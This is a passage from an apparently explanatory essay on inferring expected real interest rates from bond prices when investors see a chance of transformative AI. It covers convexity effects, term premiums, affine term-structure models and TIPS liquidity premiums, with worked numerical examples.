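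To find the forward rate, we average the values of a payment in the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With continuous compounding, 100 units due in year 30 will be worth 100e^(−0.12 × 15) = 16.5 in year 15 if the rate is 12%, and 100e^(−0.015 × 15) = 79.9 if it is 1.5%. The average is 0.2 × 16.5 + 0.8 × 79.9 = 67.2. A payment of 100 that costs 67.2 fifteen years earlier earns about 2.65% a year, so the forward rate for years 15 to 30 is nearly a full point below the average forecast.

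The forward rate at a single date is an average of 12% and 1.5%, weighted by how much each outcome contributes to the bond's value. In year 30, the 12% outcome contributes 3.3 of the 67.2 units, or 4.9%. The forward rate is therefore 0.049 × 12 + 0.951 × 1.5, or about 2.0%.

| Year of payment | Value in year 15 if the rate is 12% | Value in year 15 if the rate is 1.5% | Average value | Weight of the 12% outcome | Forward rate | Average forecast |
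|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 54.9 | 92.8 | 85.2 | 12.9% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| 25 | 30.1 | 86.1 | 74.9 | 8.0% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 16.5 | 79.9 | 67.2 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% |

A distant payment is worth little today if rates turn out to be high, so most of the bond's price reflects its value if rates stay low. Someone who knew the two possible rates and treated the forward rate for year 30 as a forecast would conclude that investors saw a 5% chance of transformative AI, when they actually see a 20% chance.

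The structure of this example comes from Weitzman's *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), which is about how to value the benefits of climate policy centuries from now. There too, the rate is known up to some date and could take one of several constant values afterward. After that date, the forward rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates, calculated with the current weights. In the AI example, it falls at 0.18 points a year at first, then more slowly as the 12% outcome loses weight.

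The result also holds with more than two possible outcomes. In *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, Brody and Hughston (2013) work out the case in which the constant rate could be any positive number and higher rates are less likely (an exponential distribution). If the average rate is *L*, a payment of 1 due in *t* years is worth 1/(1 + *Lt*) today, so the forward rate is *L*/(1 + *Lt*). An average of 3.6% gives a forward rate of 2.3% after 15 years.

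Making the AI outcome more extreme barely changes bond prices. In Chow and colleagues' baseline, 30% growth means a real rate of 31%. If 31% replaces the 12% in the example, the average forecast rises to 7.4%, but the forward rate for years 15 to 30 rises only from 2.65% to 2.97%. The forward rate for year 30 alone falls from 2.0% to 1.6%, because the AI outcome now contributes almost nothing to the bond's value. Even if the payment were worthless in that outcome, as it would be after human extinction, the forward rate for years 15 to 30 would be only 2.99%.

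Halperin's remark that nobody could miss the effect of 30% growth on interest rates holds if investors are confident that such growth is coming. But if they see a 20% chance of it, the forward rate for years 15 to 30 is at most about 1.5 percentage points higher than if they saw none, and ordinary changes in premiums could hide much of that difference.

Andrews and Farboodi derive a similar effect for uncertainty about growth. In their model, AI changes the growth rate permanently after some year *k*, and investors' uncertainty about the new rate has a standard deviation of *s*. This uncertainty lowers the forward rate between years *k* and *h* by

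½*γ*²(*h* − *k*)*s*²

where *γ* is the curvature of utility. For years 10 to 30 and a standard deviation of two points, the reduction is 0.4 points if curvature is 1 and 1.6 points if it is 2. News that made investors expect faster growth but also less sure of it could therefore leave distant forward rates unchanged or even lower them.

### Why very long rates can't fall

At extremely long maturities, the pull towards low-rate outcomes becomes so strong that rates can rise but not fall. Dybvig, Ingersoll and Ross (1996), in *Long Forward and Zero-Coupon Rates Can Never Fall*, proved that if riskless profits are impossible, neither the zero-coupon yield nor the forward rate at infinite maturity ever falls.

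Suppose that tomorrow all long yields will be either 2% or 4%, with equal probability. Today's price of a bond that matures in *T* years is then roughly the average of e^(−0.02*T*) and e^(−0.04*T*). This gives a yield of 2.85% for 30 years, 2.57% for 100 years, and 2.07% for 1,000 years. As the maturity grows, the 4% outcome contributes less to the average price, and today's yield approaches 2%, the lowest value it could have tomorrow. A very long yield could therefore rise to 4% tomorrow but could barely fall.

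The original proof contained a hidden assumption, roughly that investors already know what the infinitely long yield will be later. In *A general proof of the Dybvig-Ingersoll-Ross-Theorem*, Hubalek, Klein and Teichmann proved the theorem without it, assuming only that riskless profits are impossible and that yields approach a limit as maturity increases. They also describe a model in which the limit rises over time because the short rate only ever jumps upwards.

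Actual 30-year yields often fall, which is consistent with the theorem. In the example, the 30-year yield drops by 0.85 points if the low outcome occurs, but the 1,000-year yield drops by only 0.07. Kardaras and Platen (2012), in *On the Dybvig-Ingersoll-Ross theorem*, proved that the largest possible fall is roughly inversely proportional to the maturity. The theorem therefore can't be used as a formula for correcting 30-year yields.

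As bonds get longer, their yields approach a rate close to the lowest long-run rate that investors think possible. Looking at ever longer bonds therefore doesn't reveal the expected rate, even if temporary influences and premiums fade away. Brody and Hughston also object to using the infinitely long yield to value social projects, because it can't respond to news that would make people want a lower rate. Weitzman adds that if rates return to an average very slowly, low-rate outcomes can dominate for centuries, but not forever.

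### Beliefs about AI also change the premium

The convexity effect depends on how uncertain investors are about future rates, and the real term premium depends on which risks worry them. News about AI can change both, as well as the rates investors expect.

Premiums vary a lot even without AI. In *Bond Risk Premia*, Cochrane and Piazzesi used forward rates to predict the extra return over the next year from holding a nominal bond of up to five years instead of a one-year bond. A single combination of forward rates explained up to 43% of the variation in these extra returns. Expected extra returns were higher in bad times than in good times, and the same combination helped to predict share returns. This suggests that much of the premium compensates investors for real-rate risk.

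With AI, even the sign of the premium is uncertain. In the example above, investors valued consumption at the start of 2042 equally in both outcomes. Suppose instead that they own shares in AI companies and become rich when AI arrives, so a unit of consumption is worth half as much to them in the AI outcome. The weight of that outcome at the start of 2042 falls from 20% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11%, and the forward rate for years 15 to 30 falls from 2.65% to 2.1%. If they instead lose their jobs to AI, and a unit is worth twice as much to them in that outcome, the weight rises to 33% and the forward rate to 3.5%. The probability of AI and the average forecast are the same in all three cases.

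Interest rates therefore depend on who buys the bonds. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model by Maresca (2026) in which AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may then expect to consume less, even though the economy grows faster, and their demand for safety lowers interest rates. In a model by Caballero (2026), the gains go to wealthy households that save much of them, which also lowers rates. These models mostly change the real short rate itself, so they weaken the link between expected growth and interest rates but don't necessarily make forward rates differ from forecasts of the short rate.

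Other mechanisms do work through the term premium. Andrews and Farboodi mention one in which good news about future productivity makes firms postpone investments they couldn't undo. Savers want safe long-term bonds in the meantime, which lowers the premium. Fear of an AI disaster that people survive could also lower it, because a bond that still pays after consumption has collapsed is valuable insurance.

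Subtracting a fixed premium from forward rates can therefore give a badly wrong forecast. Suppose the investors who would become rich from AI initially give it a 5% chance. The forecast of the real short rate at the start of 2042 is 2.03% and the forward rate is 1.77%, so the premium is −0.26 percentage points. If they raise the probability to 20%, the forecast rises to 3.6% but the forward rate rises only to 2.67%, because the premium is now −0.93 points. An economist who corrected the new forward rate with the old premium would get 2.93% and miss more than 40% of the rise in the expected real short rate.

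## How do term-structure models separate expected rates from premiums?

The premium in a forward rate changes with investors' beliefs and circumstances, so economists use term-structure models to estimate it separately for every date and maturity. These models price bonds of all maturities together. The standard version is the affine model, in which each yield is a constant plus a weighted sum of a few factors, which are numbers that change from day to day and move the whole yield curve.

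Term-structure models need only a few factors because yields of different maturities mostly move together. D'Amico, Kim and Wei (2010), in *Tips from TIPS*, found that three factors account for more than 97% of the variation in weekly changes in nominal Treasury yields between three months and ten years. Economists call these factors level, which moves all yields by similar amounts; slope, which moves short yields relative to long ones; and curvature, which moves the middle of the curve relative to its ends.

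An affine model has two equations for these factors. The first describes how they actually move over time and gives the expected real short rates. The second adjusts the first for investors' dislike of risk and gives the bond prices. The real term premium is the gap between the real yield implied by those prices and the average expected real short rate over the bond's life.

### A model with one factor

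In the simplest case, the only factor is the real short rate itself, and it moves according to

d*r* = *κ*(*μ* − *r*)d*t* + *σ*d*B*

Here *r* is the real short rate, d*r* is its change over a very short time d*t*, *μ* is its long-run average, *κ* is the speed at which it returns to that average, *σ* is its yearly volatility, and d*B* is a random shock that averages zero. When *r* is above *μ*, the first term pulls it down. The gap shrinks by a constant proportion each year on average, so the expected real short rate in *n* years is

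E[*r*(*n*)] = *μ* + (*r* − *μ*)e^(−*κn*)

Owners of long bonds lose money when *r* rises, and they may want compensation for that risk. Let *λ* be the extra yearly return they require for each unit of volatility. If *λ* is 0.3, a bond whose price typically moves by 5% in a year has to earn 1.5% a year more than short loans do. The model allows this compensation to change with the factor, so that *λ* = *λ*₀ + *λ*₁*r*. Bonds then have the same prices as they would if nobody cared about risk and the short rate moved according to

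d*r* = *κ*ₐ(*μ*ₐ − *r*)d*t* + *σ*d*B*ₐ

The subscript *a* stands for "risk-adjusted". The two equations have the same volatility, and their other parameters are related by *κ*ₐ = *κ* − *σλ*₁ and *κ*ₐ*μ*ₐ = *κμ* + *σλ*₀. The model that Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues used for very long rates is the special case in which *λ*₁ is zero, so the two speeds, *κ* and *κ*ₐ, are equal.

The forward rate *n* years ahead depends only on the risk-adjusted equation:

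*f*(*n*) = *μ*ₐ + (*r* − *μ*ₐ)e^(−*κ*ₐ*n*) − ½*σ*²[(1 − e^(−*κ*ₐ*n*))/*κ*ₐ]²

The first two terms add up to the risk-adjusted mean, and the third is the convexity effect. When *κ*ₐ is close to zero, the third term becomes ½*σ*²*n*², the formula for a random walk. The yield at maturity *n* is the average of the forward rates up to that point:

*y*(*n*) = *μ*ₐ + (*r* − *μ*ₐ)*b*(*n*) − *c*(*n*)

where *b*(*n*) = (1 − e^(−*κ*ₐ*n*))/(*κ*ₐ*n*) and *c*(*n*) is the average convexity effect.

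Economists can estimate the risk-adjusted speed *κ*ₐ from the way yields move together. If the forward rate ten years ahead moves by 0.37 points whenever the short rate moves by one point, then e^(−10*κ*ₐ) = 0.37 and *κ*ₐ is 0.1. Every trading day provides new comparisons across many maturities, so estimates of *κ*ₐ and *μ*ₐ are fairly precise. The actual speed *κ* and average *μ* don't appear in the pricing formulas. To estimate them, economists have to observe how quickly rates return to their average, or ask people what rates they expect.

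### From a yield to an expected rate

Suppose the risk-adjusted equation has a speed of 0.1, an average of 3% and a volatility of one percentage point, and the ten-year real yield is 2.28%. The real short rate is not quoted in any market, so the first step is to infer it from this yield. At ten years, *b* is 0.632 and *c* is 0.08 points, so 2.28 = 3 + (*r* − 3) × 0.632 − 0.08. The real short rate is therefore 2%.

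The second step uses the actual equation to calculate the expected real short rate. If past data give an average rate of 1% and an adjustment speed of 0.2 per year, half of any gap between the current rate and the average is expected to close in about three and a half years. With a current rate of 2%, the expected rate ten years ahead is 1 + (2 − 1) × e^(−2), or 1.14%.

The last step is to compare the expected rate with the forward rate for the same date. Subtracting the convexity effect of 0.20 points from the risk-adjusted mean of 2.63% gives a forward rate of 2.43%. This is 1.3 points above the expected rate, and the difference is the real term premium of 1.5 points minus the convexity effect.

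If the actual speed is instead 0.05, half of a gap takes about 14 years to close. The expected rates are then higher, but the yield curve is the same because the pricing formulas contain only the risk-adjusted numbers.

| Years ahead | Forward rate | Expected real short rate if *κ* is 0.2 | Expected real short rate if *κ* is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 5 | 2.32% | 1.37% | 1.78% |
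| 10 | 2.43% | 1.14% | 1.61% |
| 20 | 2.49% | 1.02% | 1.37% |
| 30 | 2.50% | 1.00% | 1.22% |
| Average of years 5 to 10 | 2.38% | 1.23% | 1.69% |

Both versions fit every bond price perfectly, so a good fit to yields is no evidence that the expected rates are right.

The two versions also divide a change in yields differently between expected rates and premiums. If the real short rate jumps from 2% to 3%, the forward rate ten years ahead rises by 0.37 points in both. With the faster speed, the expected rate for that date rises by 0.14 points and the premium by 0.23, while with the slower speed, the expected rate rises by 0.61 points and the premium falls by 0.24.

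### The same model with three factors

With several factors, the single numbers become lists and tables of numbers, but the logic stays the same. If *X* is the list of factors, the model is

- actual movements: d*X* = *K*(*μ* − *X*)d*t* + *Σ*d*B*
- risk-adjusted movements: d*X* = *K*ₐ(*μ*ₐ − *X*)d*t* + *Σ*d*B*ₐ
- short rate: *r* = *δ*₀ + *δ*₁ · *X*
- yields: *y*(*n*) = *a*(*n*) + *b*(*n*) · *X*

The list *μ* holds the average of each factor. The table *K* holds the speeds at which the factors return to these averages, and it also allows each factor to affect the others. *Σ* holds the volatilities. The number *δ*₀ and the weights *δ*₁ turn the factors into a short rate, and the dot means "multiply each factor by its weight and add up". The constant *a*(*n*) and weights *b*(*n*) come from the risk-adjusted equation and from the condition that no combination of bonds offers a riskless profit.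 The expected short rate in *n* years is

E[*r*(*n*)] = *δ*₀ + *δ*₁ · [*μ* + e^(−*Kn*)(*X* − *μ*)]

With three factors, *K* contains nine numbers and *μ* contains three. The compensation for risk also has twelve adjustable numbers, which is enough to make any actual equation consistent with any risk-adjusted one. Bond prices on a single day therefore provide no information about the twelve numbers in *K* and *μ* that determine the expected rates.

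These models usually hold *Σ* constant, so the convexity effect at each maturity is constant too. This is a problem in the AI debate because news about AI could make investors less certain about future rates. That uncertainty would lower forward rates through the convexity effect, but the fall would appear in the estimates as a lower expected rate or a lower term premium.

### What surveys add

The actual equation is hard to estimate because interest rates change slowly. Kim and Orphanides (2005) point out in *Term Structure Estimation with Survey Data on Interest Rate Forecasts* that rates may return to their average too few times in 5 to 15 years of data for researchers to measure the speed of return precisely. They estimated a three-factor model on data from 1965 to 2003 and again on data from 1990 to 2003, and got quite different expected rates and premiums for the same years.

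The estimates are also biased, because rates in a short sample seem to return to their average faster than they really do. In the one-factor model, the estimated speed exceeds the true one by roughly 4 divided by the number of years of data. The TIPS data from 1999 to 2026 cover about 27 years, so if the true speed were 0.05, a typical estimate would be about 0.2. An economist would then report an expected rate of 1.14% for year 10 when the right answer was 1.61%. Switching from monthly to daily data doesn't help, because the bias depends on how many years the sample covers.

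If interest rates in a model return to their average too quickly, the model's forecasts for distant years hardly change, and almost every movement in a distant forward rate looks like a change in the premium. A question-and-answer page on the Federal Reserve's *Three-Factor Nominal Term Structure Model* mentions several models in which the nominal short rate expected five to ten years ahead has barely changed since the 1980s or 1990s. This is hard to believe, because the Fed's overnight rate was above 6% in all but two months of the 1980s, whereas in 2004 and 2005 policymakers typically put its normal level between 3.5% and 4.5%.

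Forecasters in surveys report the rate they expect, so their answers contain no term premium. Kim and Orphanides use forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate from *Blue Chip Financial Forecasts*, a survey of professional forecasters. They treat each forecast as the model's expected rate plus a random error, and estimate the size of the errors along with the model's other parameters. If the forecasts were worthless, the estimated errors would be very large and the results would be the same as without them. In simulated data, where the true values are known, adding survey forecasts made the estimates less biased and more precise.

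Forecasters' answers may not match bond investors' beliefs. Kim and Orphanides cite earlier research that found interest-rate surveys biased and inefficient, which is one reason they allow for errors in the survey answers. But if forecasters and bond investors persistently disagreed, for example about AI, the models' estimates could wrongly include the disagreement in the premium. The Blue Chip questions also cover only about the next eleven years, so they provide no direct evidence about expected rates in the 2040s.

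### Models of nominal bonds

Two of the best-known models cover only ordinary Treasuries. One, published by Adrian, Crump and Moench in 2013, uses no surveys. Its factors are five principal components of nominal yields, which are weighted averages with weights chosen to capture as much of the yields' movement as possible. Anyone can calculate these averages from the yield curve, so the whole model can be estimated with ordinary regressions. The first step regresses the factors on their own past values, which gives the actual equation. The second measures how bond returns respond to the factors, and the third uses these responses to find the risk-adjusted equation.

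Kim and Wright (2005), in *An Arbitrage-Free Three-Factor Term Structure Model*, apply the method of Kim and Orphanides to weekly yields from July 1990, at maturities from three months to ten years. They infer the model's three unobserved factors with the Kalman filter. Each week, the filter predicts the factors from the previous week's estimates, compares the yields implied by those predictions with actual yields, and revises the factors to reduce the difference. When a survey comes out, the filter also compares its forecasts with those implied by the factors and revises the factors in the same way. The surveys cover the bill rate six and twelve months ahead, and the average rate expected from six to eleven years ahead.

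Kim and Wright used the model to study Greenspan's conundrum. Between late June 2004 and late July 2005, the nominal forward rate ten years ahead fell by 1.5 percentage points. They estimate that 1.2 points of this drop came from a lower term premium and that the expected short rate fell only slightly. In a version that also uses inflation data, lower compensation for real-rate risk accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in nominal term premiums.

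Published term premiums are defined in different ways. The Federal Reserve defines the premium as the forward rate minus the expected short rate, which includes the convexity effect. Adrian, Crump and Moench exclude that effect. In the one-factor example, the first definition gives a premium of 1.3 points for year 10 and the second gives 1.5.

### Models of nominal and indexed bonds together

A nominal model can give an expected real short rate only when it is combined with an inflation forecast. Joint models therefore add an equation in which expected inflation also depends on the factors. The expected real short rate is then the expected nominal short rate minus expected inflation, apart from a small adjustment for inflation risk. This approach requires extra assumptions, but it can use nominal yields, which go back much further than TIPS yields and so provide more data for estimating how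 fast the factors return to their averages.

D'Amico, Kim and Wei began by checking whether TIPS yields contain anything that nominal yields don't. If TIPS yields were just the real part of nominal yields, nominal yields at several maturities should explain most of the movement in ten-year breakeven inflation, which is the nominal yield minus the TIPS yield. In weekly data from 1999 to early 2007, nominal yields explained only 32% of it. D'Amico and colleagues think the missing factor is probably the poor liquidity of TIPS, especially in the market's early years.

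Their model has three unobserved factors that drive real yields, expected inflation and nominal yields, plus a fourth that affects only TIPS. The liquidity premium can depend on all four. An update by Kim, Walsh and Wei (2019), also titled *Tips from TIPS*, uses nominal yields and surveys of bill rates and inflation from 1983 onward, TIPS yields at 5, 7 and 10 years, and the consumer price index.

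In effect, the model estimates the real yield from nominal yields, inflation and surveys, and treats the rest of the TIPS yield as a liquidity premium. The split therefore relies heavily on the inflation equation. If that equation understates expected inflation, for instance, the estimated real yield is too high and the liquidity premium too low.

*Decomposing Real and Nominal Yield Curves* (Abrahams, Adrian and colleagues, 2012) extends the regression method of Adrian, Crump and Moench to TIPS. A 2015 revision uses monthly data from January 1999 to November 2014, for maturities up to ten years. Three of its six factors are principal components of nominal yields, and two are principal components of the movement in TIPS yields that the other factors don't explain.

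The sixth factor is a liquidity index built from market data. One ingredient is the average distance between TIPS yields and a smooth fitted curve, which widens when traders can't exploit mispricing. The other is dealers' trading volume in nominal Treasuries relative to their volume in TIPS. Anyone can see what is in the index, but the liquidity correction is limited by how well these two measures capture liquidity.

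The model of Abrahams and colleagues matches most yields to within a few basis points, but its results for expected rates are strange. For much of the period, the estimated real term premium five to ten years ahead is larger than the forward rate, so the expected real short rate is negative. Abrahams and colleagues point out that, although they use no surveys, their inflation forecasts for the same horizon agree with the Blue Chip survey, at around 2.5%. Kim and colleagues suspect that these forecasts are stable for the wrong reason, because the model's factors return to their averages in less than five years. That criticism seems right, since a forecast that hardly moves will match a stable survey whether or not the factors return to their averages at the correct speed.

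The joint model by Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch (2010) has a simpler structure. Nominal and real yields each have their own level factor but share their slope and curvature factors. The original version uses nominal yields from 1995 onward and TIPS yields from 2003 onward. This leaves out the first years of TIPS trading, when the market was least developed, but the model does not correct for liquidity after that.

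### A model of TIPS alone

Christensen and Rudebusch (2019), in *A New Normal for Interest Rates?*, use only TIPS, not nominal bonds. Because TIPS payments rise with consumer prices, each payment has roughly fixed purchasing power. TIPS prices therefore depend on expected future real short rates, compensation for the risk that those rates will change, and liquidity. The model needs no equation for expected inflation and no inflation risk premium.

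Using only TIPS makes the estimates less vulnerable to mistakes about inflation, which are especially likely for periods such as the pandemic and the price surge that followed. It also largely avoids a problem from 2009 to 2015, when the Federal Reserve held its overnight rate near zero. Nominal short rates could hardly fall further then, and standard affine models don't allow for such a limit. But without nominal bonds, the data start only in 1998, which makes it harder to estimate how quickly rates return to their mean.

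The basic version has level, slope and curvature factors, and the real short rate is the sum of the first two. In the risk-adjusted equation the level factor follows a random walk, while the other two fade at a common speed *ν*. The yield at maturity *n* is

*y*(*n*) = *L* + [(1 − e^(−*νn*))/(*νn*)]*S* + [(1 − e^(−*νn*))/(*νn*) − e^(−*νn*)]*C* − *c*(*n*)

where *L*, *S* and *C* are the level, slope and curvature factors and *c*(*n*) is the convexity effect. The estimate of *ν* is about 0.38, so slope and curvature have almost no influence on forward rates twenty or thirty years ahead. Those rates are essentially the level factor minus the convexity effect. For the expected rates, the actual equation allows all three factors to return to their averages.

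Most other models use yields from a fitted zero-coupon curve, so any errors in fitting the curve carry over into the models. Christensen and Rudebusch instead use the prices of individual TIPS. They add up the value of each bond's interest payments and principal and compare the total with its market price. This total isn't a simple weighted sum of the factors, so they need the extended Kalman filter. They drop bonds within a year of maturity and ignore the indexation lag and the deflation floor. Ignoring the floor is reasonable in normal times, but it may have distorted the estimates for late 2008, when the floor on new bonds was valuable.

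The second version adds a liquidity factor. Investors discount the payments of bond *i* at the rate

*r*ᵢ = *r* + *β*ᵢ(1 − e^(−*η*ᵢ × age))*Z*

where *Z* is the liquidity factor for the whole market, *β*ᵢ is the bond's sensitivity to it, *η*ᵢ sets how fast this sensitivity grows, and age is the time since the bond's issue. The idea is that buy-and-hold investors gradually absorb more of each issue, which leaves less of it to trade. Bonds of different ages therefore respond differently to the same market conditions, and these differences reveal *Z*. For example, an old 20-year TIPS and a newer 10-year TIPS may mature on the same day, so that expected real rates affect both in much the same way.

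Adding a liquidity factor halves the typical error in fitting TIPS yields, from 8.7 to 4.3 basis points, but raises the number of estimated parameters from 17 to 151. Without this factor, any liquidity premium ends up mainly in the estimated term premium. Christensen and Rudebusch average the two versions because the simpler one omits a real effect on yields and the larger one depends on its assumption about ageing bonds.

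| Model | Data | Factors | Treatment of TIPS liquidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adrian, Crump and Moench | Nominal yields | Five principal components | Not needed |
| Kim and Wright | Nominal yields from 1990, surveys of bill rates | Three unobserved | Not needed |
| Abrahams and colleagues | Nominal and TIPS yields from 1999, consumer prices | Three nominal, two TIPS, one liquidity | Index built from market data |
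| D'Amico and colleagues, as updated | Nominal yields from 1983, TIPS yields from 1999, consumer prices, surveys of bill rates and inflation | Three common, one liquidity | Premium depends on a separate unobserved factor and on the three common ones |
| Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch | Nominal yields from 1995, TIPS yields from 2003 | Two levels, shared slope and curvature | None |
| Christensen and Rudebusch, basic version | Prices of individual TIPS from 1998 | Level, slope, curvature | Left in the premium |
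| Christensen and Rudebusch, liquidity version | Prices of individual TIPS from 1998 | Level, slope, curvature, liquidity | Separate sensitivity for each bond |

### What the models deliver, and what lies beyond ten years

The usual output for real rates is the average expected real short rate from five to ten years ahead:

r* = ⅕ × (sum of E[*r*(*n*)] over *n* from 5 to 10 years)

Strictly, the sum is an integral because the models work in continuous time. Christensen and Rudebusch chose this window because most temporary shocks should have faded after five years, while rates more than ten years ahead are too hard to estimate from the available data. In their 2026 paper, they compare four daily series of this kind. One comes from the model of D'Amico and colleagues, one from the model of Christensen, Lopez and Rudebusch, and two from their own TIPS-only model. The highest and lowest of the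 four typically differ by about a percentage point.

All the formulas can also produce an expected rate for 2050, but as *n* grows, e^(−*Kn*) shrinks towards zero and the forecast approaches a constant that doesn't depend on today's yields. In the TIPS-only model, this constant is the average of the level factor plus the average of the slope factor. With data up to 2016, it is 3.49% − 2.36%, or about 1.1%, in the basic version and 3.69% − 1.78%, or about 1.9%, in the version with liquidity.

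The published estimates of *K* also show how quickly the forecasts approach their long-run average. The slowest-moving combination of factors closes half of the gap to its long-run average in about six years in the basic version and about four in the liquidity version. After 25 years, only about 6% of the gap remains in the basic version and 2% in the liquidity version. A forecast for the early 2050s from either version is therefore almost entirely an estimate of the long-run average, and today's bond prices have very little effect on it.

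The alternative is to assume that the level of real rates follows a random walk in the actual equation too. The expected rate for 2050 then moves one for one with today's estimate of the level. In the one-factor example, an actual speed of zero makes the expected rate 2% at every horizon, whereas a speed of 0.2 makes it 1% after thirty years. Christensen and Rudebusch report that their main results hold up under the random-walk assumption, but those results concern rates five to ten years ahead. They also note that it is hard to distinguish a random walk from a very slow return to average in samples of the usual length. The forecast for 2050 therefore depends mainly on an assumption that is hard to test.

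The maturities a model uses matter a great deal if investors expect AI to change the economy at a particular time. Suppose that at the end of 2026 they became certain that the real short rate would be three points higher from 2047 onwards, but no different before then. If premiums didn't change, yields up to twenty years wouldn't move, and the 30-year zero-coupon yield would rise by one point. The estimates of Kim and Wright, Abrahams and colleagues, and D'Amico and colleagues wouldn't change, because they use no yields beyond ten years.

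The TIPS-only model uses 30-year bonds, but its three smooth factors can't reproduce a jump that starts in year 20. The model would fit part of the rise with a higher level factor, offset at short maturities by a lower slope factor, and leave the rest as pricing error. Slope usually returns to its average faster than level does, so the estimated real short rate for the 2030s would probably rise, even though investors had not changed their forecasts for those years. The estimate for 2050 would hardly change, even though investors had raised their forecasts for that year by three points, and the model would attribute most of the increase in the forward rate to the term premium.

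## How much do liquidity and safety distort government bond yields?

After we remove the real term premium and the convexity effect from a TIPS yield, what remains reflects the liquidity and safety of TIPS as well as the expected real short rate. TIPS are harder to sell than ordinary Treasuries, which raises their yields. Investors also value the safety of TIPS as US government debt, which lowers their yields.

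### Why TIPS are harder to trade

At the end of 2019, investors held about $1.5 trillion of TIPS, or 9% of the Treasury's marketable debt. Many belong to pension funds and insurers, which buy them to match payments due decades later and rarely sell them. In *The TIPS Liquidity Premium*, Andreasen, Christensen and Riddell (2020) compared the prices at which dealers buy and sell. For older five- and ten-year TIPS between 2011 and 2016, the difference was equivalent to about 4 basis points of yield, compared with 0.4 basis points for ten-year Treasuries issued in those years.

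A trading cost of four basis points of yield is about 0.4% of the price of a ten-year zero-coupon bond. It lowers the return by 0.4 percentage points for an investor who sells within a year, but by less than 0.1 points a year for one who holds the bond for five years. Investors who may have to sell early therefore want a higher yield. Selling also tends to become more expensive as a bond ages, and buyers who expect this pay less for the bond from the start. As a result, TIPS yields overstate the real interest rate.

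### Estimates from surveys and trading conditions

Until 2004, ten-year breakeven inflation was almost always lower than the inflation that survey respondents expected. D'Amico and colleagues point out that the inflation risk premium could explain this only if it was mostly negative and very volatile, whereas most research finds it positive and fairly smooth. A liquidity premium is a simpler explanation, because it raises TIPS yields and so lowers breakeven inflation.

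In the 2010 version of the joint model, the liquidity premium was 1 to 2 percentage points in the early years and then declined. Measures of trading conditions explained about 80% of its movements, which supports the idea that it reflects liquidity. In later estimates from the model, the premium reaches about 1 point in the early years and 3 points in the 2008 crisis.

Pflueger and Viceira regressed breakeven inflation on measures of expected inflation and of how easily bonds trade, rather than using a full term-structure model. If breakeven inflation falls when trading conditions worsen and expected inflation stays the same, they attribute the fall to liquidity. *An Empirical Decomposition of Risk and Liquidity in Nominal and Inflation-Indexed Government Bonds* (2011) puts the liquidity premium at around 70 basis points in normal times. In their 2015 paper, they estimate that the ten-year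 TIPS yield would have averaged 64 basis points lower if TIPS had been as liquid as nominal Treasuries.

The regressions leave out the inflation risk premium, which probably makes their estimates of liquidity's effect too high. When investors fear a recession, bonds become harder to trade, and investors also want less compensation for inflation risk because they associate weak growth with low inflation. Both changes reduce breakeven inflation, but the regressions can attribute the whole fall to liquidity. Kim and colleagues found that since 1999, weekly changes in their estimated inflation risk premium have had a correlation of −0.37 with changes in the extra yield on risky corporate bonds, a common measure of market stress. From July 2009 onwards, the correlation was −0.67.

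### An estimate from the ageing of bonds

Andreasen and colleagues infer the liquidity premium from price differences between TIPS of different ages, as Christensen and Rudebusch do in the liquidity version of their model. The Andreasen model also uses nominal Treasury yields and corrects for the guarantee against deflation, but it uses no surveys or trading measures.

For TIPS with up to ten years to maturity, the premium averaged 34 basis points from July 1997 to December 2013. It was close to zero in early 2000 and during much of 2005, but reached 77 basis points after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and 268 basis points after Lehman Brothers failed. For the most recently issued ten-year TIPS, the premium averaged 25 basis points and rose much less in the crisis, so most of the distortion in 2008 was apparently in older bonds.

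Allowing for liquidity cuts the model's typical error in fitting TIPS yields from 14.6 basis points to 4.9, but this is weak evidence because the extra parameters would improve the fit anyway. The inflation forecasts are a better test because the model uses no data on expected inflation. The liquidity correction reduces the typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead from 1.52 percentage points to 1.26, about the same as the Blue Chip survey's error. However, these forecasts cover the same years that Andreasen and colleagues used to estimate the model.

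The method probably misses part of the premium. If investors want an extra 20 basis points on every TIPS regardless of its age, comparing old and new bonds won't reveal it. The model would treat those 20 basis points as part of the real interest rate.

### The comparison with inflation swaps

An investor can use an inflation swap to turn a TIPS into something very like an ordinary Treasury. The investor buys the TIPS and agrees to pass on its inflation adjustment in exchange for a fixed rate. Suppose the ten-year TIPS yield is 2.0% and the swap pays 2.6%. Together they earn about 4.6% a year in dollars. If the ten-year nominal Treasury yields 4.3%, the TIPS and swap yield about 0.3 percentage points more, even though the payments are nearly identical and the same government issued both bonds.

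Fleckenstein, Longstaff and Lustig documented this gap in 2014. It equals the inflation swap rate minus breakeven inflation, so calculating it requires no statistical model. Dittmar, Hsu and Roussellet, in *Internet Appendix for Default Risk and the Pricing of U.S. Sovereign Bonds*, report that it averaged 30 to 36 basis points, depending on maturity, and exceeded 200 at the height of the crisis. The deflation guarantee lowers TIPS yields, so the gap would be slightly larger without it.

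Inflation swaps are also thinly traded. In April 2012, brokers handled only about two a day, worth around $350 million. Dittmar and colleagues still consider the market fairly liquid because the difference between buying and selling rates was below 3 basis points, but Andreasen and colleagues are more doubtful. Driessen, Nijman and Simon (2017) found that swap rates include their own liquidity risk premium. If so, the gap overstates how much less liquid TIPS are than nominal Treasuries.

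| Method | Average premium or gap, ten-year bonds unless stated | Crisis peak |
|---|---|---|
| D'Amico and colleagues: joint model with surveys | 61 basis points, up to 2013 | About 300 |
| Pflueger and Viceira: regressions on trading conditions | 64 basis points, 1999 to 2014 | Much larger than in normal times |
| Abrahams and colleagues: joint model with a liquidity index | 38 basis points, up to 2013 | Above Andreasen and colleagues' estimate for the newest bond |
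| Andreasen and colleagues: ageing of individual bonds | 25 basis points for the newest bond, 34 for all up to ten years, 1997 to 2013 | 268 for all up to ten years |
| Inflation swaps | 30 to 36 basis points, depending on maturity | More than 200 |

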